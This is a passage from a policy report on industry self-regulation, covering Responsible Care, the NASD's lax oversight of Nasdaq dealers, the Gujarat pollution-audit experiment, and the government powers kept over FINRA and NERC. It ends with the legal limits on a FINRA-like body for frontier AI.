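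A more basic problem is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A plant with excellent procedures could satisfy an honest auditor and still release as much as it had the year before. The studies therefore give good reason to doubt audits of management systems, but they are much weaker evidence about inspectors who measure results or, like INPO's, watch people at work.

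Certification has looked more useful elsewhere. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also relies on outside auditors and doesn't set emission limits. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants with the certificate cut their pollution more than plants without it, although another study found almost no link. Companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so those that do may already be keen to improve. Responsible Care required every member to get certified, including those that would rather not have, so it is a harder test and probably a better guide to what happens when an industry body imposes audits on everyone.

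### Members got fewer visits from the government

A company may also join because it hopes officials will scrutinize it less. Li and Khanna (2018) tested this using OSHA inspections in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* They focused on planned inspections because other visits often follow an accident or a complaint, and so reflect how a plant is performing at the time.

Members of Responsible Care had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and their inspections may have been more lenient. The difference wasn't large enough to lower a member's overall chance of an inspection. Careful companies would still value this benefit, which the association could not have provided alone.

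Lighter inspection makes sense if members are safer, because the agency can send its inspectors to more dangerous plants. But if membership brings no safety advantage, as Li and colleagues found for 1995 to 2010, the agency is relaxing its checks because of membership alone. Lighter inspection also makes the effect of Responsible Care harder to measure. The program might have made members somewhat more careful while fewer government visits made them somewhat less so, and a study that measured only the combined effect could find no effect.

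### How far the evidence goes

The table sets out the main results. Each one compares members with non-members in the American chemical industry.

| Study | Years | What it measured | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | No faster improvement, and possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | 15.9% higher because of membership |
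| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Li and colleagues | 1995–2010 | Serious accidents | No significant effect of membership |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | Toxic emissions | No discernible effect of outside certification |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | Serious accidents | No significant effect of outside certification |

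The evidence against relying on membership to control pollution is fairly strong, since researchers using different methods found no clear benefit. The evidence that membership prevented accidents is weaker because it comes from a single study of the early years, and the estimated effect varies more than fourfold depending on the method.

All six results come from one mild programme, so they can't show how members would have behaved if they had expected to lose something valuable. That makes them weak evidence about a body like FINRA. Voluntary schemes in other industries have had mixed results too. Li and colleagues mention a study of Sustainable Slopes, a programme for American ski resorts. The study found no evidence that participants did better than other resorts. Studies of 33/50, a voluntary federal programme to reduce toxic releases, have reached different conclusions about whether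 it worked.

King and Lenox think INPO may have succeeded because the nuclear regulator backed it. They suggest that an industry body needs "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's performance and are independent enough to act on it. These could be a government agency, an independent certifier, journalists or a campaign group.

Outsiders can test whether membership makes firms safer only if they have information that the industry doesn't control. Researchers could test Responsible Care because federal law had required chemical plants, including those of non-members, to report their emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. King and Lenox doubt that a similar study would be possible in most other industries. Without such records, an industry body could fail for years while its members' own assessments showed steady progress.

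## Why do private supervisors go easy on their members, and what prevents it?

Strict supervision costs members money, and members usually have a good deal of control over the industry body that supervises them. The body can therefore become lenient through decisions that each look reasonable at the time, even if the people who run it are honest.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, failed in this way. It supervised American brokers and dealers and also ran the Nasdaq stock market. Its most influential members were market makers, dealers who continually quote a price to buy a share and a slightly higher price to sell it. In 1996 the SEC published a highly critical report on the NASD, and the NASD settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

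### How members influence their supervisor

Members pay for their own supervision. In a voluntary body, the staff who write a large firm's inspection report know that the body would lose its dues if the firm resigned. Compulsory membership weakens that threat, but the staff may still think of members as customers. The NASD promoted "customer service" throughout the organisation, and its managers asked member firms to rate the examiners who inspected them. An examiner who finds many violations probably won't get the best ratings, although the SEC accepted that a regulator can learn from comments on its staff's competence.

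Members also sit on boards and committees. Market makers held most of the seats on Nasdaq's board and on the committees central to the NASD's disciplinary process. NASD staff needed permission from a district committee of industry members to bring a case, and the same committee then decided it or approved a settlement. Investors and other brokers had no comparable representation.

People also move between the body and its members. An examiner who hopes for a better-paid job at a member firm has a reason not to antagonize it, though an ambitious examiner may instead be strict to show how good she is at finding faults. People can also have divided loyalties without changing jobs. Some employees of NASD members sat on its committees while holding positions in trade associations, and associations controlled by market makers worked closely with the NASD's staff on ideas for new rules.

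Finally, members often want the body to promote the industry as well as police it. A supervisor that competes to win business for the industry may treat a scandal as bad publicity instead of investigating it. The NASD did this for several years.

### The prices that nobody would undercut

In the early 1990s, share prices on Nasdaq moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. But for many shares, dealers quoted only even eighths, such as $20¼ or $20½, and never $20⅜. The spread, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices, therefore couldn't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the spread, when competition might have cut the loss to $125.

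Some market makers enforced this convention themselves by complaining over the phone to dealers who narrowed their spreads, or by refusing to trade with them. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had expressly agreed to the convention, but it still cost investors money.

The SEC found that the NASD knew about the convention by June 1990, when members of its Trading Committee discussed it and one called it an "ethic". The committee concluded that it was an internal matter for a traders' association, which left the problem to the people who profited from it. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the convention and the peer pressure behind it in a memo to top management. He recommended protecting dealers from harassment when they offered better prices, but the NASD still didn't investigate.

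When a 1994 study suggested that market makers might be tacitly colluding, the NASD publicly denied it and looked for research to discredit the study. The NASD had been worried about wide spreads, but mainly because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication for $1,000, and the NASD explained in an internal memo that poor results could bring bad publicity.

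### Strict with the wrong firms

Influential members may also want the body to be strict with other members. Nasdaq had an automatic system that filled small orders at the prices market makers were quoting. Market makers widely disliked it and complained repeatedly about the brokers who used it most. The NASD responded by setting up a telephone line for reports of violations, conducting special sweeps to examine these brokers, and bringing disciplinary cases.

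The NASD also made it harder for more of these brokers to join. In New York, committees made up largely of people from market-making firms encouraged close scrutiny of applicants likely to trade this way, which greatly delayed some applications. The committees also pressed for restrictions that the NASD's own rules didn't allow. The SEC took no position on whether particular brokers had broken the rules, but it objected to the imbalance. When these brokers filed several thousand complaints that market makers had refused to trade at their quoted prices, an NASD committee ruled out disciplinary action on most of them, using criteria that conflicted with the rule it was supposed to enforce.

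Even a rule that seemed to protect investors may have worked against them. The NASD capped each market maker's spread at 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the same share. If that average was 40 cents, the cap was 50 cents. If the three market makers with the narrowest spreads cut them to 20 cents, the others had to come down to 25. This gave market makers another reason to pressure those who offered better prices.

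Outsiders can learn more about a supervisor by comparing how it treats its powerful members with how it treats their rivals, and by checking which rules it doesn't enforce, than by counting its cases. Judged by case count, the NASD might have looked tough in 1994, when it brought 65 formal cases under this rule against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms.

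### A model of lax supervision

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) offers one explanation for why an SRO would be lax even when its members compete hard for customers. It assumes that the SRO tries to make its members as well off as possible. The SRO decides how often to investigate members for fraud and how heavily to punish them, and the members then compete by offering contracts to customers. In this model, the SRO investigates less than customers would want.

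Members can gain from lax supervision even when they compete for customers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a broker can make $1,000 by cheating a customer, but loses both the $1,000 and his fee if investigators catch him. With an 80% chance of getting caught, a fee of $250 is just enough to keep him honest, because cheating would give him a 20% chance of keeping $1,250, which is also worth $250. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the fee has to be $1,000. A rival can't win the customer by charging less, because the customer would expect the rival to cheat. Lax supervision therefore keeps fees high for all members, including the honest ones.

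The threat of government inspection changes the SRO's calculation, because it can be better for members to have a strict SRO than a government inspector. Suppose strict self-policing costs the members 2, in millions of dollars or any other unit, and government inspection would cost them 5. If the body stays lax, the government steps in with probability p. The members' expected cost is then 5 × p, so the body turns strict only if:

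5 × p > 2, or p > 0.4

Suppose strict self-policing imposes a burden of 2 on members, and government inspection a burden of 5. If laxity brings a 30% chance of government intervention, its expected burden is 1.5, so members accept the risk. At 50% the expected burden is 2.5, so they are better off policing themselves strictly. A more burdensome inspection lowers the tipping point. If its burden were 10, a chance of just over 20% would be enough to make strict self-policing the better choice.

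This simplified example assumes that strict policing always keeps the government away and that laxity has no other bad effects, such as accidents or lost customers. It also gives the body only two choices, though a real body could do just enough to look strict. Members also differ, and a careful firm may already do most of what a strict body would demand.

It also treats the chance of intervention as fixed, which is probably the most misleading assumption, because the threat works only if the industry can't persuade the government not to intervene. Suppose members can reduce the chance from 50% to 20% by spending 0.5 on lobbying. Their expected cost falls to 1.5, so lobbying is cheaper than strict policing.

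*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experimental test of the model, in which an SRO can create monopoly power for its members and government oversight can remove much of it, even if the government inspects less efficiently than the SRO. The results matched these predictions, which is encouraging, but an experiment can't show whether a real government's threat is credible.

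The NASD's record provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. The table shows the formal cases it brought against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange.

| Year | Cases for refusing to honour a quoted price | Cases for breaking trade-reporting rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 |

Firms were breaking rules before 1995 despite the low numbers. Dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, which was 40 times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC concluded that the NASD made these offences a priority only after learning that the SEC was concerned about them. This is what the model predicts, although one body's response to one investigation is limited evidence.

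More investigations don't necessarily make customers better off, either. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, compare investigations with damage to a firm's reputation as ways to discourage fraud. An investigation leads to a penalty only if it uncovers fraud, while customers who leave after poor results may be punishing an honest firm that had bad luck. Members therefore prefer investigations, but the threat of investigation can crowd out the penalties to reputation and leave customers worse off. Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry, if joining Responsible Care protected companies from their critics.

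### Accountants got a new supervisor but kept the same paymaster

Companies hire accounting firms to audit their accounts, and investors rely on the results. American accounting firms used to supervise themselves through peer review. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in charge instead.

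*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the Board was set up as a private non-profit corporation with powers to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and set fines. The magazine Regulation (2003), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Board a "quasi-governmental entity" under SEC control. It questioned whether more regulation was the right answer to failed regulation, since the SEC's own oversight had been lacking. This is a fair warning not to assume that a public supervisor will be vigilant, but it doesn't justify a return to peer review.

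The reform gave auditors a new supervisor, but companies still hired their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had wanted the law to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The Act restricted which other services an auditor could sell to a company it audited, though an auditor that displeased a client could still lose that client.

Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the company under audit didn't hire its auditor directly. So they created one.

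### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Two rules were meant to keep auditors honest. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate.

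Few people trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably invented readings without measuring anything. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to end the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but lost.

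For the experiment, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and chose about half at random for new rules. The other plants continued under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
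- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

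Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some plants under the old rules, so that the researchers could compare the two systems. The next table shows the share of readings for particles in boiler smoke that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. A reading in this range shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
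|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that some continued.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants they hadn't been able to choose as clients. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is the most useful finding for anybody designing an industry body, because it suggests that a dishonest inspector may become fairly honest when somebody else assigns and pays for the work.

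The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the team found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, mostly because of cleaner water. It found no significant change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

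But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were mostly far above the limits, where the regulator was most likely to act. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

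Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes probably also depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still invent readings. If re-checks were the only change, plants could still look for a lenient auditor.

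They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have found ways to collude with the colleges.

### What an industry body could copy

An industry body can easily assign inspectors itself, as INPO and FINRA already do. They also pay their inspectors from pooled funds, so no single firm can get a better report by threatening to hire someone else. But pooling doesn't solve the whole problem when the money comes from the members. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the study, whereas the members of an industry body jointly control its income and may all prefer gentle inspections.

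Re-checks by outsiders deal with this more directly. If a university or government laboratory repeats one inspection in five at random, an inspector who falsifies five reports has only about a one in three chance that none of them will be re-checked. Outsiders therefore need to repeat only some of the body's inspections, but the body needs to give them access without warning, and their results should go to somebody other than the inspectors' bosses.

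Random assignment suits some inspections better than others. A new auditor can measure the pollution from a boiler in a day, but may take months to understand a complicated company's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that for such work it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year. The auditor would have time to learn the accounts, but could also become friendly with the client.

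### Boards, levies and hiring limits

Another common remedy is to give a majority of board seats to public governors, who have no material business tie to the firms the body supervises, so that they can outvote the industry. The NASD gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board in early 1996. They may well have helped it to stay strict, but they arrived too late to explain why its cases against large firms increased in 1995. The SEC's investigation is a better explanation.

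Public governors usually work part-time and learn what is happening from the body's staff, so they can miss problems that the staff don't mention. If the industry nominates them, it will tend to choose agreeable ones. Limiting the industry's board seats does not remove the body's dependence on the industry. For example, ICoCA's certification deadline moved even though companies hold only a third of its board seats.

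A levy is a compulsory charge set by a fixed formula. If the law requires firms to pay it even after they resign from the body, a large firm can't threaten to cut the body's income by leaving. Setting the rate for several years at a time would also help, since the industry couldn't respond to a year of strict supervision by cutting the next year's budget. Firms would still lobby whoever sets the rate, and a body with a guaranteed income may become wasteful. But having too few inspectors can make a body lenient, so protecting its budget is worth some waste.

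A government agency can also order an industry body to spend more on supervision. As part of its settlement, the NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years, and the SEC's annual report (1996) says this took the place of a financial penalty. This was sensible because a fine would have left the NASD with less money for examiners.

Hiring limits are meant to stop inspectors from going easy on firms in return for a future job. A body could forbid inspectors to inspect a former employer, or to join a firm they have recently inspected. These limits make recruiting harder, and applicants may want higher pay if they can't easily return to the industry. A narrow limit seems better than a broad one, because an inspector who moves to a firm she has never inspected does little harm, and banning such moves would mostly discourage good applicants.

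### Splitting promotion from enforcement

The NASD created separate subsidiaries to regulate its members and to run the Nasdaq market. Each subsidiary's board had equal numbers of people from inside and outside the industry. The NASD also promised to protect its staff from members' commercial interests in disciplinary and regulatory matters. These changes made it harder for worries about Nasdaq's image to influence an investigation, but the parent organisation still had an interest in both subsidiaries.

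Complete separation, which the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted between its proposed safety institute and the American Petroleum Institute, removes that remaining conflict, but it can also weaken a voluntary body. The British drug association could cut Novo Nordisk off from its briefings and working groups, but a body that only enforced rules would have had less to take away. Separation therefore works best where membership is compulsory, or where customers and insurers insist on membership.

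Independent outsiders may also know too little to catch a clever firm. Even after documenting how much harm the market makers had done, the SEC let industry representatives keep a majority on each NASD disciplinary panel because they understood the market. It also had the NASD appoint legally trained hearing officers to preside. FINRA's panels still work this way.

Gujarat's engineering colleges were experienced in measuring pollution, and they were independent because they audited a different class of factory and so never competed for business from the plants they re-checked. Other industries could also look for experts in neighbouring fields. This is easiest when the work has a standard method, as water sampling does. Judging whether a control room crew has become careless takes more experience of the particular job, and most of the people who have it work for the industry.

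An industry body can still use those people without letting them control the outcome. They can help inspectors spot faults and can explain to a panel how serious the faults are, while staff with no commercial interest decide which cases to bring. The NASD agreed to this kind of change in 1996, when it took away its district committees' power to block cases.

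## What must the government keep when it delegates supervision?

The SEC could make the NASD stricter in 1996 because Congress had given it a good deal of power over the organisation. The SEC had started with much less. According to a Cato Institute commentary, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, described the original plan as letting the stock exchanges take the lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun behind the door, hoping never to use it. Congress extended this approach to dealers outside the exchanges in 1938, which led to the NASD. By 1975 Congress had seen enough gaps in self-regulation to put more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions under SEC review, and to make it easier for the SEC to change rules and enforce the law itself.

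An industry body can write weak rules, put off writing any, ignore a favoured firm's violations, or punish an unpopular one unfairly. Each failure calls for a different reserve power, so one is rarely enough. Two American SROs show how these powers work together.

FINRA formed in 2007 when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that supervised brokers. It is a private corporation, and Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) notes that it is the only registered national securities association. Public governors outnumber industry governors on its board. Some industry seats are reserved for small, midsize and large firms, and firms of each size elect their own governors.

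The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces rules that keep the high-voltage grid from collapsing. The rules were still voluntary in 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a single reliability organisation. FERC chose NERC the next year. NERC's rules bind every company that owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid, member or not, so a utility can't escape them by leaving NERC.

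| Power the agency keeps | What it prevents | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or rewriting rules | Rules that suit the members | Approves most new rules and can rewrite old ones | Approves a rule or sends it back, but can't write one |
| Ordering a rule by a deadline | Stalling | Can write the missing rule itself | Can name the subject and set the date |
| Inspecting the SRO | Failures that the SRO hides or doesn't notice | Examines FINRA's work | Audits NERC and reviews its performance every five years |
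| Enforcing directly | Leniency towards a favoured firm | Can investigate and sue brokers | Can investigate and penalise utilities |
| Hearing appeals | Unfair punishment | Reviews sanctions, then a federal court can | Reviews penalties, then a federal court can |
| Approving the budget | Too few inspectors, or waste | Reviews changes to fees, but has no vote on the yearly budget | Approves the budget every year |
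| Withdrawing recognition | An SRO that refuses to reform | Can end FINRA's role, or remove directors for cause | Can suspend or end NERC's certification |

Congress wanted engineers to write reliability rules, so FERC can't write them itself. Section 215 requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a rule affects competition. This division is sensible because NERC's members know the equipment but have a stake in which companies a rule helps.

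FERC's power to set deadlines partly makes up for its inability to write standards itself. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation at Metcalf, California, and disabled 17 transformers. NERC had no mandatory standard for protecting substations from physical attack. In March 2014 FERC gave it 90 days to propose one. NERC did so in May, and FERC approved the standard in November. NERC's standards often take years, so the order helped. But if NERC had proposed a poor standard, FERC could only have sent it back and waited again.

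Control of an industry body's budget affects all the government's other powers over it. When FINRA shrank its staff in 2025, the SEC had no formal vote on whether enough examiners would remain.

Withdrawing recognition is the most drastic of these powers and probably the hardest to use. Neither FINRA nor NERC has a rival that could take over, so an agency that withdrew recognition from either one would have to do the work itself at short notice. The SEC's milder powers to remove a director or take over a case are more credible threats, for the reason Braithwaite gives in discussing agencies that can only revoke a licence.

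### Japan's crypto exchanges

Japan recognised an SRO for a technology industry that was only a few years old and had just suffered a large theft. In January 2018 thieves took about 58 billion yen ($530 million) in a digital currency called NEM from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange. Coincheck had kept the coins in a wallet connected to the internet. The law also let it trade while it waited for its licence.

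Two trade associations had previously failed to agree on a common supervisor. Within months of the theft, the country's 16 licensed exchanges founded what is now the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association (JVCEA). The Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator, recognised it in October 2018, although the association had no proven record and thieves had robbed one of its founders, the exchange Zaif, only a month earlier.

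Licensed exchanges join JVCEA as Class 1 members. Companies that have applied for a licence, or intend to, can join as Class 2 members. This lets the association start supervising a company before the FSA has licensed it, which addresses the gap in supervision that Coincheck had been in. Coincheck joined as a Class 2 member before it got its licence in January 2019.

An exchange doesn't have to join JVCEA, but since 2020 the FSA can refuse a licence to a non-member whose internal rules don't match the association's. A company that distrusts its competitors can therefore stay out of their association, but it doesn't get easier rules. The government also kept the power to set stricter rules than the association's. JVCEA let customers trade with up to four times the money they had deposited, and in 2020 the government lowered the limit to two times.

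JVCEA struggled with the work. It vetted each new coin that a member wanted to sell, and applications piled up. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that the FSA had sternly warned it for delaying rules against money laundering. The FSA also complained that it couldn't tell how the board reached its decisions, and that directors, staff and members communicated poorly. People the newspaper spoke to said many of the staff had retired from banks, brokers and government and knew little about the technology. This was a rather serious failing, because governments usually delegate to get expertise they lack.

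JVCEA responded to the backlog in March 2022 with a "green list" of 18 widely traded coins that members could sell without a full review. This sped up approvals, partly by reducing the amount of checking. Security also remained a problem. In May 2024, thieves took about 48 billion yen from DMM Bitcoin, a licensed exchange, and the FSA itself investigated and ordered the company to improve.

The FSA has complained about JVCEA and worked around it, but has not replaced it. In December 2025 an advisory panel recommended moving crypto trading from Japan's payments law to its stricter securities law and banning insider trading. Japan seems to be following the American path, in which the industry body remains but the government makes more of the decisions.

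### Horse racing and the limits on private power

The Constitution requires American agencies to keep some of these powers. It gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only if it is subordinate to an agency that supervises it. Judges disagree about how much supervision is enough, mainly in cases about horse racing.

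In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to oversee the Authority, but at first it had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even an unwise one. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy.

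The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in November 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, a power modelled on the SEC's over FINRA. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

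Courts still disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional. The Authority and a private contractor can investigate people, demand records, search barns and impose fines without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine later, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime. If the accused person settles, the FTC may have nothing left to review. The FTC has no role when the Authority sues somebody to stop a violation.

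Duncan compares this to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets. He argues that the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the tickets afterwards. He also describes a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

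The Sixth Circuit has upheld the same powers twice, most recently in December 2025. Its judges reason that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to control enforcement, for example by forbidding overbroad subpoenas. Duncan replies that an agency can't use a rule to change a division of work that Congress wrote into the statute. A statute for another industry can avoid this argument by giving the agency the power to approve or stop enforcement. That should satisfy the Sixth Circuit's test and meet much of Duncan's.

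Both courts also had to consider *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. The Court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) use a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet service for people who would otherwise go without. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they took effect. The decision helps anyone designing an SRO because it shows which controls the Court considered important. But the company made no policy and mostly did arithmetic, while a safety supervisor has to make judgements.

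The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Authority still operates in Texas and Mississippi. It isn't enforcing its rules in Louisiana or West Virginia because of other litigation. On 15 May 2026, states challenging the Sixth Circuit's decision asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's August response, describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC. Duncan thinks the Authority is in charge. If the Supreme Court takes the case, it may have to choose between those descriptions.

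### Alpine and the power to expel

Duncan said FINRA differs from the Authority because the SEC can enforce securities law itself, remove FINRA's directors and end FINRA's role. He expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, has spent years arguing that it isn't.

FINRA accused Alpine of taking more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of their funds, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine’s Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. FINRA tried to expel the firm through a fast-track process. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision.

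The ruling was narrow. According to a summary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it would close Alpine's securities business, and a later win at the SEC couldn't undo that. One judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole fast-track case. He thought FINRA's general approach to investigation and enforcement violated the nondelegation doctrine, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

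Alpine wanted a broader ruling, but the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in 2025. On 23 April 2026 a federal trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the suit. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, she ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and found that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell said an appeals court would have to hear that claim.

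FINRA has therefore won so far on nearly everything except immediate expulsion. But Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine plans another appeal. In a separate case in Delaware, Boustead Securities and others argue that FINRA can shut a firm out of the market merely by publishing a complaint, before the SEC has done anything. If judges accept that argument, an agency's review of the final penalty won't be enough, and the agency might also have to approve the charges.

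### Could AI have a FINRA?

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that an AI version of FINRA would be unconstitutional however closely an agency supervised it. He relies on the Appointments Clause, under which the President usually nominates federal officers and the Senate confirms them, though Congress can let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law without being appointed in any of these ways. Morgan therefore concludes that FINRA itself is unlawful and that Congress can't copy it for AI.

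Together, this objection and the nondelegation doctrine make it hard to choose how tightly the government should control an SRO. With too little control, the SRO may have too much independent power for a private body, but with too much, a court may decide that it is really part of the government and needs properly appointed officers. Alpine's lawyers used a version of this argument against FINRA.

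The courts have given the Appointments Clause argument little support. The appeals court in Alpine's case didn't decide the question. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against the horse racing body because it considered the body private, though it struck down the body's enforcement powers. The trial court in that case had pointed out that the government didn't create the body and doesn't appoint its directors. An AI body founded by companies would be in a similar position, but one that Congress created and whose board the President chose might not be.

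The best reply to Morgan is to give a private AI body less power than FINRA has. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy sums up his proposal as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action. A federal agency could approve, reject or rewrite any binding rule, and would review serious sanctions before they took effect. Hoefer points out that FINRA changed its rules after the 2024 Alpine decision and then won in Howell's court.

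This deals well with the concern about expulsion. It answers Morgan less completely, because he objects to private people examining firms and enforcing the law as well as having the last word. Duncan would probably also ask who decides to open an investigation and whether a company can refuse to cooperate. The Cato commentary goes further. It would have an agency decide when to compel disclosure, impose a sanction or block a model's release, or at least promptly review a private body's decision before it took effect. Private bodies could still set test methods and carry out audits. If Congress combined this with Hoefer's design, only government officers could force a company to do something. Morgan's objection would then be much weaker, though he would still dislike the policy.

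Government review takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons to use a private body. The Cato commentary warns that each new approval or appeal makes an SRO more like the slow agency it was supposed to replace. Fixed deadlines would help. A NERC penalty, for example, can't take effect until the 31st day after NERC reports it to FERC, which gives FERC a set period to step in. But an overworked agency may let the deadline pass without acting every time. A month is also far too long in an emergency, which is another reason to allow temporary stop orders.

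Hoefer also wants any compulsory scheme to expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This seems a more practical threat than letting an agency withdraw recognition, since the deadline would arrive without anyone having to declare the body a failure. But it would also give the largest developers a scheduled opportunity to lobby for weaker supervision.

### When rivals agree on safety

Antitrust law limits an industry body even if it has no government power, because its members are competitors making agreements with one another. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls antitrust the central limiting doctrine for private governance of AI. Courts allow competitors to set safety standards together, but several Supreme Court cases show how competitors can misuse those standards.

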